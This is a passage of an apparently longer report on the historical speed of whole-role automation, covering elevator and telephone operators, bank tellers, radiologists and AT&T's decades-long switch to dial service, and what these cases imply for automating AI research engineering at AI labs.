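# The historical speed of whole-role automation as evidence about automating AI research

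## What does it mean to automate a whole role?

A whole role is automated when machines do every task in a job and employers no longer need a person to do it. This is much rarer than the automation of single tasks, which happens in nearly every workplace. Elevator operators are the usual example. Buildings employed them to drive the car and open its doors until passengers began pressing the buttons themselves. Telephone operators who connected calls by hand are another example. Economists study such cases mostly to learn how machines affect employment and wages, but the cases also bear on the newer question of how soon AI systems could do all the work of the engineers who build them.

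Those engineers work at AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs already give a good deal of research work to their own systems. It is hard to discuss whether this will eliminate a role, and how quickly, without defining terms and dates carefully.

### Tasks, roles and occupations

A task is a single piece of work that a person or a machine can do, such as debugging a program. A role is the set of tasks that an employer hires one kind of worker to do, such as a cashier's work at one supermarket. An occupation is broader, such as cashiers in general. The ILO (2007), the United Nations' labour agency, defines a job as the tasks and duties of one person, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are highly similar.

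Most of the historical evidence is about occupations, because that is what censuses count. A forecast about AI labs concerns one role at a handful of firms, and official statistics are too coarse to show it. O*NET, the standard American database of occupations, describes about 1,000 jobs. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the closest entry for people who build frontier models is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose listed tasks are so vague that they could cover almost anything done on a computer. It therefore proposes a list of more than sixty tasks specific to AI R&D.

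Machines usually take over a role one task at a time. In the cashier's case, the barcode scanner replaced reading and typing prices, and the card terminal replaced much of the counting of change. Supermarkets kept hiring cashiers because somebody still had to check a customer's age or deal with a label that wouldn't scan. Even if machines did nine tenths of the original work, the shop would still need a person at the till. The role ends only when the shop has handed each remaining task to a machine or the customer, or decided to do without it.

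David Owen of Epoch AI makes the same distinction in *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), a review of the economics literature. He separates full automation of a task from partial automation, where a tool makes the worker more productive, and from deskilling, where the task comes to need less skill. None of these removes a role by itself, and employment may even rise. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist James Bessen found that detailed occupations that used computers had grown faster than others since 1980, even when the work was highly routine. The occupations that used computers took work from other occupations, so the people who lost out were often not those whose tasks the computer had taken over.

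In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher applied the distinction to their own job. They gave a 10 percent chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could move a finished article from Google Docs to the organisation's website and newsletter, slowly but without help, and a 50 percent chance by mid-2028. They added that such dates did not mean they expected to be out of work by early 2029.

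### Four dates, and several true answers

Accounts of automation disagree about its speed partly because they time different things. Four dates matter in each case:

1. The working substitute. A machine does the core task of the role in practice, whether or not many employers use it. A patent alone does not count.
2. First serious adoption. Some employers begin to rely on the machine for ordinary work and not just for trials.
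3. Peak employment. The number of people in the role stops growing and begins to fall.
4. A 90 percent fall. One worker remains for every ten at the peak. The measure stops short of zero because a few workers can linger for decades (some old buildings still have an elevator operator).

The adoption lag is the time from the arrival of a working substitute to its wide use by employers. The decline period is the time employment takes to fall 90 percent from its peak. A cutover is the switch of one site or firm from people to machines, which may take a single day.

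Suppose that in an invented trade, a machine that can do the core task exists by 1900, employers begin to install it in 1920, employment peaks in 1950, and nine in ten workers have gone by 1965. A historian who counts from the first working machine would say automation took 65 years, and one who counts from the peak would say 15. A worker whose plant switched over on a Sunday night in 1958 would say it happened overnight. All three are right, because they are measuring different things. Employment also grew for thirty years after employers started buying the machine, which can happen when demand for the product grows faster than the machine saves labour. A forecaster in 1949 who looked only at the number of jobs would have seen no sign of decline.

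The same confusion can arise with real cases. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* dates the automatic elevator to 1900 and adds that Americans needed another five decades to feel comfortable in one. Those fifty years run from the invention to its acceptance by the public, so they don't show how quickly operators were replaced once building owners decided to do it. Similarly, telephone companies could convert one exchange in a night and still need decades to convert them all.

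### What research engineers do

A research engineer at an AI lab builds, runs and analyses the experiments and training runs behind new models. A training run is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit data. The largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so mistakes are expensive.

Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted their work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. For example, suppose a team suspects that a different way of relating the words in a text to one another would let a language model learn just as well with less computation. Somebody first has to decide that the idea deserves time on the chips. An engineer then plans a fair comparison, changes the model's code, prepares the dataset and writes the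 tests that will measure the outcome. The engineer reserves chips, launches the job and watches the logs. If the run crashes, the engineer has to reproduce the error, find its cause (perhaps a bug or a broken machine), fix it and restart. Somebody must then judge whether any difference in the results comes from the idea or from a mistake in the set-up. The engineer reports the result, and the team decides whether to try the change at a larger scale.

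Some research tasks matter more than the time spent on them suggests. In Owen's account, coding and monitoring runs take a lot of time, whereas choosing a research direction takes little dedicated time but is crucial to the project's productivity.

Much of the job is more mundane than running experiments. The blogger vorushin, writing for software engineers considering a move to a lab, describes a lot of "classical" engineering, such as storing and serving data, tracking metrics, and designing software that both scientists and engineers can use. A rarer skill is getting more out of the chips, which cost billions and which no lab has to spare. Anthropic's advert for a *Research Engineer, Discovery* lists similar duties, including building data pipelines and evaluation systems and removing infrastructure bottlenecks, and offers a salary of $340,000 to $425,000.

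Other people at the labs set direction. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with lab staff, forecasters and policy experts. In its account, the roles of research scientist and research engineer overlap, but scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises, rank ideas and divide up computing power, while engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets and simulated environments.

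The overlap matters for any forecast. AI could take over all of research engineering while people still chose every experiment if the role means only coding and operations, but not if it includes choosing experiments and judging their results. The wider definition seems closer to the jobs that labs advertise. In another advert, for safety research, Anthropic expects the new hire to contribute ideas, figures and writing to papers as well as run experiments.

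### Agents

The systems that might take over this work are agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step work, such as writing code and running experiments. An agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. If an agent is told to find out why a training run crashed, the model writes a command to open the log. Other software runs the command and returns the output, the model writes the next command, and the loop continues until the run works again or the agent stops without fixing it. Older coding assistants suggested a few lines and waited for a programmer to accept them, whereas an agent can work for hours and start other agents to share the work.

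Lab announcements often name agents after jobs. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern by the tasks it can do, which are well-defined research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The announcement is evidence about the first of the four dates, and only for part of the role.

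### Why forecasters care

Replacing elevator operators with machines makes elevators cheaper to run, but automating AI research produces machines that are better at AI research. Agents that run more experiments could find improvements sooner, and those improvements would make the next model a more capable agent. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". According to Epoch AI, this possibility is why many experts want to know when AI research will be fully automated.

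The loop could stall rather than explode, either for lack of computing power or because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about the odds, though most accepted that an explosive scenario is possible and worth preparing for. Toner and colleagues name two dangers that would grow even with partial automation. People would understand less about how new models were developed, since they would have more work to check and less time to check it. Governments, the public and the labs would also have less time to react to each new capability. OpenAI also sees a benefit in automation, because an automated researcher could work on safety, but concedes that it does not yet know how to reach self-improving AI safely.

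Some acceleration is already under way. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The figure comes from METR's outside evaluation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

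AI development can speed up without anyone losing a job. Toner and colleagues point out that agents could sideline human staff before a lab changed whom it hires and fires. A lab might keep every research engineer on the payroll for a year after agents had taken over the work. For the speed of AI progress, the dates that matter are when a working substitute appears and when labs adopt it. Employment records are most informative about when employment peaks and falls, so we can't directly apply the length of a decline in census data to an AI lab.

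### Two intuitions

Many people who know the history expect a slow transition. In TIME's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*, Bessen calls the automation of entire jobs "a very unrealistic picture" of technology and of how complex human jobs are. A more recent version of the argument starts from software engineering, where AI is furthest along and few regulations limit its use. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe the work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it. AI reduces the work in the middle layer, but they argue that more capable models will not overcome the barriers to automating the outer two. In September 2026 Narayanan extended the argument to AI labs. On this view, AI may take over anything that people can specify as a task,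 and people will keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise.

The opposite intuition is that AI research could be automated faster because labs differ from earlier adopters. The owner of an office building had to buy an automatic elevator and then persuade passengers to ride in it. A lab makes its own models, and its staff often use them before the public can. Toner and colleagues add that these staff know which tasks suit the models, and that developers naturally tailor new models to the work they know best, which is their own. One lab employee at the workshop had used internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built by hand. Competition between labs also encourages faster automation. Each generation of models takes on tasks that the last one could not do, and models can help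 design their successors, which automatic elevators never did.

Neither side's best evidence is enough to prove its conclusion. Software engineers kept their jobs through the first years of coding agents, but workers in the invented trade also kept theirs for three decades after employers began to install the machine. The thousand environments show one employee producing much more, but not being replaced. The two camps disagree about who will do the work left over once agents do everything that a person can write down as an instruction. Narayanan expects people to keep doing it, while those who expect a fast transition think a later model will do it, possibly one that agents helped to build.

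## How often has automation eliminated an occupation?

In the best-known count, Bessen checked which of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census still existed in 2010. Dozens had disappeared, but he attributed only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation.

### How Bessen counted

The census changes its list of occupations every decade, so Bessen used IPUMS, a project that makes old census records comparable, to match the 1950 list to later ones. When an occupation becomes too small, statisticians fold it into a larger category. Bessen therefore looked for the reason whenever a 1950 occupation had since been renamed or merged into a broader group.

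Most of the occupations that disappeared, such as boardinghouse keeper, did so because demand for their services fell. Telegraph operators disappeared because a newer technology made the telegraph obsolete. Bessen doesn't count this as automation because people stopped sending telegrams, rather than having a machine take over the operator's tasks. Fox News reports that 32 occupations were lost to falling demand, five to obsolescence and one to automation.

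The rate therefore depends on which causes are counted. Automation ended about 0.4 percent of the occupations in sixty years. Adding the obsolete ones raises the figure to about 2 percent, and counting every cause raises it to 14 percent. With so few cases, a single judgement can change the result a lot. For example, Bessen excludes self-service, reasoning that an airline ticket kiosk only moves work from the agent to the traveller. Elevator passengers press their own buttons, so on a strict reading even the elevator operator could be partly a self-service case.

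The low rate also doesn't show that employers keep people on when machines can do everything. Bessen describes the automation of those sixty years as extensive but almost entirely partial. In nearly all of the 271 occupations, no machine could do the whole job, so employers never had to decide whether to keep a person in it. Finding out what employers do when they have that choice would require counting only the occupations that a machine could fully perform. That group is far smaller than 271 and includes the elevator operator. In 2016, Bessen accepted that AI might fully automate jobs in the future, but thought it unlikely to do so in more than a few occupations in the near term.

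### Counting narrower jobs

A census occupation can survive while many of the jobs inside it disappear. US employment offices matched workers to vacancies using a more detailed list, the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Its 1977 edition defined 12,099 occupations, according to the National Academies, or about 45 for each of Bessen's 271 census occupations. The Census Bureau's own index of job descriptions has about 35,000 occupations and 15,000 specialised variants each decade, SciTechDaily reports.

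A list of 271 occupations is too coarse to show the disappearance of a job as narrow as comptometer operator, an office worker who used a mechanical calculator. *Firm Technology Upgrading Through Emerging Work* (Atalay and Sarada, 2020) traced job titles through millions of advertisements in the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Around 1950, 0.2 to 0.3 percent of all the advertisements were for comptometer operators, but by 1970 few or none were.

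Because Bessen's list starts in 1950, it also omits occupations that machines had already eliminated and those that appeared later. The second omission is large, since *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2023) found that most current employment is in job specialties introduced since 1940. Some of the newer titles have already disappeared. "Figure clerk", another title for financial office work, was rare in the 1940s, and 98 percent of its advertisements appeared between 1950 and 1988.

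The records don't support replacing Bessen's rate with one based on narrow job titles, because titles disappear for reasons other than automation. The first edition of the Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in 1939, had about 17,500 definitions, some 5,400 more than the 1977 edition. But according to the introduction to the 1991 edition, the 1977 edition added over 2,100 definitions and modified or combined several thousand others, so some titles disappeared because officials tidied the list. Employers also rename jobs, and even an occupation that really disappears may not have been automated. For example, the electronic calculator replaced the comptometer operator's machine, but somebody in the office still had to do the sums, so the case is closer to the telegraph operator than to the elevator operator.

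The best available substitute for a count of occupations eliminated by automation is a count of steep declines. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked 669 occupations from 1999 to 2018. Only 21 of them, about 3 percent, shrank by half or more per decade, and those 21 held 1 percent of all jobs in 1999. An occupation that halves every decade takes about 33 years to fall by 90 percent, so even most of these declines were probably not on course to finish within a few years. The figures cover declines from every cause, including offshoring and changes in taste as well as automation.

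Steep declines were more common in small occupations. Among occupations with fewer than 50,000 jobs, those that shrank this fast held 4 percent of the jobs, compared with 0.3 percent among occupations with more than 250,000. Research engineering at AI labs is a small role inside a broad official category, so Bessen's 0.4 percent is probably too low a starting point for it.

### Bank tellers

Although cash machines took over much of the work of paying out and accepting money, total US bank teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, according to Fortune (2026). Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches had become cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. In the 1980s, many people had expected tellers to become obsolete.

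Bessen said cash machines were widely deployed later, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and found that the number of full-time equivalent tellers had grown by 2 percent a year since 2000. Other factors also affected these numbers. Deregulation helped increase bank employment until the early 1980s, and a crisis among American savings banks later reduced it.

Tellers have since become much less common, though accounts of the story often leave this out. Government statisticians forecast in 2017 that teller jobs would fall by about 8 percent through 2026, but Bankrate (2019) reported that the number had fallen by slightly more than that after just one year. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 percent, and the fall in job postings at almost two thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, an occupational profile updated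 in August 2026, counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13 percent fall by 2035.

Its explanation is more about bank branches than cash machines. Customers who deposit cheques by phone don't visit a teller, and banks have been closing branches. Newer cash machines can also issue debit cards, and video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several locations.

Anyone who predicted in 1985 that bank tellers would soon disappear was wrong for at least 25 years. Teller employment began to fall soon after 2010, however, so the job's survival until then did not prove that it was safe. The occupation is still far from eliminated. At the average pace of decline since 2010, a 90 percent drop in employment would take around ninety years, though there is no particular reason to expect the pace to stay constant.

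### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Some radiologists agreed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics quotes a warning in a paper from a leading radiology journal that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology".

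The ten years have now passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in that time, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 there were 7,469 advertised vacancies, of which 1,470 had been open for more than sixty days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection of 5 percent growth in radiology employment from 2024 to 2034, against 3 percent for all occupations.

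The only contrary figure is a small decline in radiologists' share of American physicians, from 4.40 percent in 2014 to 4.26 percent in 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not settle on a cause, and the number of radiologists still rose slightly over those years.

Hinton's prediction was much more accurate about the technology than about the job. Knowable Magazine reports that radiologists now work alongside AI that matches or exceeds their performance. But diagnosis takes only about a third of their time, according to an estimate in a post by the economist Gans, who was present when Hinton made the prediction in 2016. Radiologists also oversee examinations, advise other doctors and train junior ones. Hinton said in 2025 that his prediction had concerned only image analysis, which makes it a forecast about automating one task rather than the whole role.

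Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads also rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made imaging cheaper and faster. The law also protects the role, because Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Even if software could do everything a radiologist does, a hospital would still need a radiologist to get paid for those scans. Radiology is therefore a poor test of what employers do when they are free to choose. Herpfer's reassurance that the job won't go away holds only until AI can do all of its tasks.

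### Occupations cited as at risk

The Bureau of Labor Statistics listed 27 occupations that widely cited writings on automation had used as examples of jobs under threat. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent from 2008 to 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for all occupations. Growth was fastest, at 13.9 percent, among the ten occupations that earlier computing had probably not affected, which therefore gave the clearest evidence about the effects of AI and robotics. Employment of interpreters and translators grew by 49 percent, even though machine translation improved rapidly.

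A few of the 27 occupations shrank sharply. Over the decade, the number of telemarketers fell by 51 percent and the number of computer programmers by 41 percent, while the bureau had projected declines of only 11 and 3 percent. It attributed most of the drop in telemarketers to "do not call" registries and caller ID, and most of the drop in programmers to offshoring. Its projections for the whole group were nearly exact, so they seem to be a fair guide to broad employment but a poor one to which occupation will collapse.

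Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports more recent figures for 18 occupations that government statisticians had flagged as exposed to AI. Together they account for about 10 million jobs. Their employment fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8 percent. Customer service representatives had some of the heaviest losses, although the earlier review showed 32 percent growth for them from 2008 to 2018. One year's data can't establish that AI was the cause, and a 0.2 percent decline is nowhere near elimination. But the jobs now considered most exposed no longer show the growth that reassured the bureau's reviewer.

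In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics also published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which sort 831 occupations into four levels of exposure. The bureau stresses that these are not forecasts of job loss. Three of the five underlying measures assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, before agents could do much useful work. All five treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, so they can't show whether one remaining task would keep a person in the job.

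### Selection on the outcome

Histories of automation tend to focus on occupations that disappeared, such as elevator operator. Choosing cases by how they ended, known as selection on the outcome, makes elimination look more likely than it was.

Suppose machines take over half the tasks in each of a hundred occupations, and five of the occupations later vanish. A historian who studies only those five will find the same sequence every time: machines take over some of the tasks, the workers carry on for years, and then the job disappears. The historian could wrongly conclude that losing half its tasks dooms an occupation, because the study leaves out the 95 that lost just as many and survived. The historian would have to study both groups to find out what separates them.

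Examples of occupations that survived can mislead in the same way. Tellers and radiologists are famous because predictions of their elimination were wrong, so a collection of such examples will make every prediction of elimination look mistaken. Neither a collection of surviving occupations nor one of eliminated occupations can show how likely a threatened occupation is to disappear.

A fairer test is to list the threatened occupations first and then see how many disappear. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk, came close to doing this. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged 37 occupations, including accountants, loan officers and couriers, to be fully automatable with the technology of the time. Bessen noted in 2016 that none of the 37 had been completely automated, and concluded that either the judgements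 were wrong or there were large obstacles to automating these occupations. But three years is a short time, given that the number of tellers took decades to start falling. The bureau's 27 occupations are a weaker test than they seem, because some of the growth from 2008 to 2018 had already happened when the predictions appeared.

The vanished occupations are therefore limited evidence for forecasts about research engineers. They can show how long each stage of automation took in jobs that machines eliminated, but not how likely the remaining tasks were to be automated once the first ones had been.

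## Why did replacing telephone operators take so long?

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a machine that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T's Bell System, which ran most American telephones, installed its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It didn't close its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, until 1978.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses AT&T's archives to explain the delay, and *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) measures what happened to the operators. AT&T looked like an ideal adopter. It had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had studied the new machines closely. It also had a lot to gain, because by the 1920s it was the largest US employer and operators made up about half its workforce.

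### What an operator did

All the telephone lines in a neighbourhood or small town ran to one building, the exchange. When someone wanted to make a call, a small light came on at the exchange's switchboard, and an "A" operator asked whom the caller wanted. Sometimes she could plug in the right wire herself. More often she passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone and completed the connection. Some calls needed a third operator to reach the right exchange. The A operator also monitored the call, timed it and wrote the ticket for the bill. At busy times an A operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a B operator 800 to 1,000. Other operators handled long-distance calls, looked up numbers or helped callers who had trouble with the line.

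Connecting the call, known as switching, was a narrow and repetitive task, which makes it sound easy to automate. But AT&T had built the rest of its business on the assumption that a person would do it:

- Customers' telephones had no dials, so AT&T had to replace them.
- The company billed from the operator's tickets, so it needed another way to monitor calls.
- In large cities a telephone number was the name of an exchange followed by four digits, and nobody could dial a name. AT&T eventually matched letters to the digits on the dial, so that callers could dial a short code for the exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that dial service might have been impossible without this.
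- Operators' wages were the main cost that rose with the number of calls. Machines turned that cost into a large investment up front, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.
- Customers had to learn to dial, and some resented it. As the communications scholar Milton Mueller points out in a remark that Gizmodo quotes, "automated" switching meant that the customer was now doing some of the work. By Bessen's rule about self-service, that part of the change would not even count as automation.

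Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay more to the links between switching and the other parts of AT&T's business than to the operators' other tasks. A simpler explanation would be that operators also did work such as writing tickets, so AT&T could not remove them until it found somebody else to do it. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this was the main obstacle, because AT&T did hand those tasks to other workers once it installed the machines.

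### A model of the delay

Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", meaning one that interacts with all the others. Their model has a firm with n activities, such as billing or running pay phones. Each activity needs a task of its own and also needs the integral task. The cost of activity i is

g(i) = 1 − ½α(s + tᵢ) − βm

Here s is 1 if a machine does the integral task and 0 if people do it, and tᵢ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. The term m is 1 if both tasks use the same method and 0 if they don't. So α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of using the same method for both. The firm also pays a fixed cost, θ, for each task it automates.

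Each activity costs 1 − β if people do everything, 1 − ½α if the firm automates only switching, and 1 − α − β if it automates everything. Automating switching alone is therefore more expensive than having people do everything whenever β is greater than ½α.

If α = 0.2 and β = 0.15 (invented numbers), an activity costs 0.85 with people doing everything, 0.90 with only switching automated, and 0.65 with everything automated. A firm that automated only switching would lose money, even though the machine works and a full conversion would cut the cost by almost a quarter. But a full conversion means paying θ for all n + 1 tasks, so the firm will wait until its market is large enough to spread that cost, or until the machines become cheaper or better. It will then probably automate everything together.

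The model explains how a useful machine could go unused for years. The study does not estimate β, so we can't tell from the model how many years of AT&T's delay had this cause. The supporting evidence is mostly AT&T's own records of the dozens of changes it had to make.

### The first thirty years

Those records also show that AT&T delayed at first partly because the machines weren't good enough. It began experimenting with automatic equipment in 1902, and in 1904 it studied exchanges that smaller companies were already running with Strowger's system. Its own trials produced no real savings and no better service. Human operators were fast and accurate, and the machines didn't match them on both counts until about 1917. That year AT&T's engineers began recommending automatic switching for large cities, where they expected it to reduce the number of operators by 70 to 80 percent. The Norfolk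 exchange switched in 1919.

Small telephone companies had a working substitute for operators in the 1890s, but big-city exchanges didn't have one until around 1917. AT&T then started adopting it almost at once.

AT&T began testing automatic switching in 1902 and found until about 1917 that it was not good enough for the company's exchanges. People who cite operators as evidence that AI will replace workers slowly can overlook this. In March 2026, for example, Semafor argued that most of today's workers will keep their jobs, because operators kept theirs for at least six decades after the invention of a machine "more than capable" of the work. The same article quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who was "super worried" about major American job losses as soon as 2026.

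### The next sixty years

Once AT&T had a good machine, the company still needed almost six decades to install it everywhere. The Great Depression slowed the work, and a wartime shortage of copper stopped it almost completely. Feigenbaum and Gross think both interruptions were too short to explain the delay. They think the main reason was the large number of small exchanges, where machines saved much less.

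A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections. That is about 50 million for 10,000 subscribers and over a billion for 45,000. In larger cities, operators had to learn more exchange names and reach more positions on the switchboard, and more operators handled each call. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore assume that the cost of manual service grows with the number of possible connections. If a machine lowers the cost per connection from c to c′, it saves about ½(c − c′)Q², so a city with ten times as many subscribers would save about a hundred times as much.

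The order in which cities switched fits this well. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. Catalina had only about 2,000 residents when it finally switched. A general shortage of workers seems to have mattered less, since cities where more young women already had jobs did not switch earlier.

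The squared formula probably exaggerates the problem, though, because it counts possible calls, and operators connected only actual ones. Census figures in the same paper show that the telephone industry had 15.5 employees per million calls in 1902 and 12.0 in 1917, before Bell installed its first dial telephones. Manual service may have been getting harder in the biggest cities, but it wasn't becoming more labour-intensive across the industry.

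The rule that large exchanges automated first had an important exception. When Bell's original patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, mostly in small towns and the countryside. Automatic switching flourished there first, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), a history published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Small exchanges struggled to offer manual service around the clock, so even a mediocre automatic switch could be worth having.

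The table shows the share of Bell telephones on dial and the number of operators in the telephone industry. The figures up to 1940 come from Feigenbaum and Gross. The last two headcounts come from Conversable Economist's *Telephone Switchboard Operators Rise and Fall* (2020) and may not cover exactly the same workers as the earlier ones.

| Year | Bell telephones on dial | Operators |
|---|---|---|
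| 1910 | Close to zero | 73,000 |
| 1920 | Close to zero | 135,000 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 |
| 1940 | 60% | 153,000 |
| 1950 | No figure | 342,000 |
| 1984 | All (since 1978) | 40,000 |

The number of operators seems to have peaked around 1950, when well over half of Bell's telephones had dials. ETHW's *Telephone Operators* also puts the peak in the late 1940s, at more than 350,000 operators. Some of the jump in employment after 1940 may come from differences in counting. But the network was still growing, and AT&T relied on operators for long-distance calls in 1940.

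The trend was easy to misread in 1940. The census had just counted fewer operators than ten years earlier, and a witness told Congress that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but this took another 38 years.

The number of telephone operators fell by 88 percent over about 35 years, from 1950 to 1984. Fewer than 2,000 were left by 2020.

### One Saturday night

The change was much faster for the operators at a particular exchange. The local Bell company chose a date, usually a Saturday, when few people made calls. At midnight, technicians cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected them to the new equipment. The cutover took a few minutes, and afterward the machine connected local calls.

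The switch to dial did not come as a surprise, because a company typically spent two to three years preparing an exchange. It had to get regulators' approval, install the equipment, hand out dial telephones and print new directories. It also needed temporary operators for the last few months. Newspapers announced the date so that readers would know when to start dialling.

Feigenbaum and Gross needed those announcements for their 2024 study of how cutovers affected employment, because AT&T had no complete list of cutovers. The researchers and their assistants went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages and combined what they found with an AT&T list of larger cities. They identified 688 cities that had switched by the 1940 census.

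Their main analysis covers 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940, most of them all at once. The researchers used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare changes in each city after it switched with changes in cities that had not switched, allowing for different trends in larger and smaller cities.

AT&T mainly hired white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 as operators. After a cutover, the number of these women working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 percent. The number had been rising in the decades before the cutover, so local employment gave no sign of the coming fall.

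The timing of each city's switch was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. This makes the comparison less likely to be misleading, because it would take a strange coincidence for something else to cause such a sudden drop in the number of operators just as each of so many cities switched.

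Operators stopped switching local calls on the Saturday night, which ended most hiring of beginners. But even locally, the role did not disappear at once. Exchanges still needed people for long-distance, information and emergency calls, and they preferred experienced operators for this harder work. The 2021 study's estimate implies a fall of about 36 percent in female operators of all ages, although the figure in its text is nearly 50.

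### What happened to the operators

To follow individual women, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same person in two censuses ten years apart, which is difficult because most women changed their surname when they married. They traced about 27,000 operators using family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch, where descendants had already matched many of the records. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhoods.

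Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as operators for a telephone company. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year and most of the women would have left anyway, so the 8-point drop represents about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. Operators over 25 did worst, and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

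Few displaced operators found other work in the telephone industry. In Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, Feigenbaum recalls a 1925 newspaper article about the switch to dial service in Indianapolis, which joked that the operators would be fine because 25 of the 250 were about to marry. Census records show no clear rise in marriages among displaced operators.

Younger women who entered the job market after a cutover did better. They were as likely to have a job as young women had been before the cutover, and they often worked as secretaries or in restaurants. The estimate is imprecise and only just rules out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs. Young women's employment did fall in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest.

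### Slow across the network, sudden at each exchange

The smooth rise in Bell's dial share is the sum of many sudden local changes on different dates. An operator in Lowell could keep her job for fourteen years after her counterparts in Lawrence had lost theirs. Operators could not have predicted from the national figures when their own exchange would switch, but they could have predicted it from the local company's preparations.

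The length of the national transition is therefore weak evidence of how long any one employer will take once it decides to automate. AT&T took decades partly because it had so many exchanges, and the machine became worth buying at different times in different places. An employer with only a few sites could have a transition more like Lawrence's than the whole country's. But it might still wait a long time before starting if its other work depends on the task as heavily as AT&T's did.

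### Was AT&T slow because it was a monopoly?

AT&T faced little competition in most places, and regulators limited the return it could earn on its capital. It might therefore have had little reason to cut costs, which would make it a poor guide to how quickly firms with competitors automate.

Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged AT&T to buy machines. The company could use the investment to justify higher prices, and newspapers often reported price rises alongside cutovers to mechanical switching. If regulators fixed its profit margin, it could earn more only by growing, and manual switchboards limited that growth. Competition might even have slowed automation by splitting the market into firms too small to recover the cost. They cite a study of cement plants, which were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns when they had more competitors.

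Replacing operators was also slow in other countries. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia made the same change between 1912 and 1991. These cases show that American regulation did not cause the delay, but they don't test the effect of competition, because state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries.

The independent companies are a better test, and they offer some evidence that competition would have sped up adoption. They competed for customers and adopted the machines before AT&T did. Yet only a handful did so in the first 25 years, and they served the small towns where all-night service was hardest to provide. Feigenbaum and Gross concede that they can't say how quickly a competitive industry would have moved. The sixty years after 1917 are therefore weak evidence about how long competing firms would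 take. The sudden fall in operator jobs at each exchange is better evidence, because it followed from connecting a machine that could already do the work, and a competitor would have had no more reason than AT&T to keep paying for both the machine and the operators.

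## How fast did other roles disappear, and what ended them?

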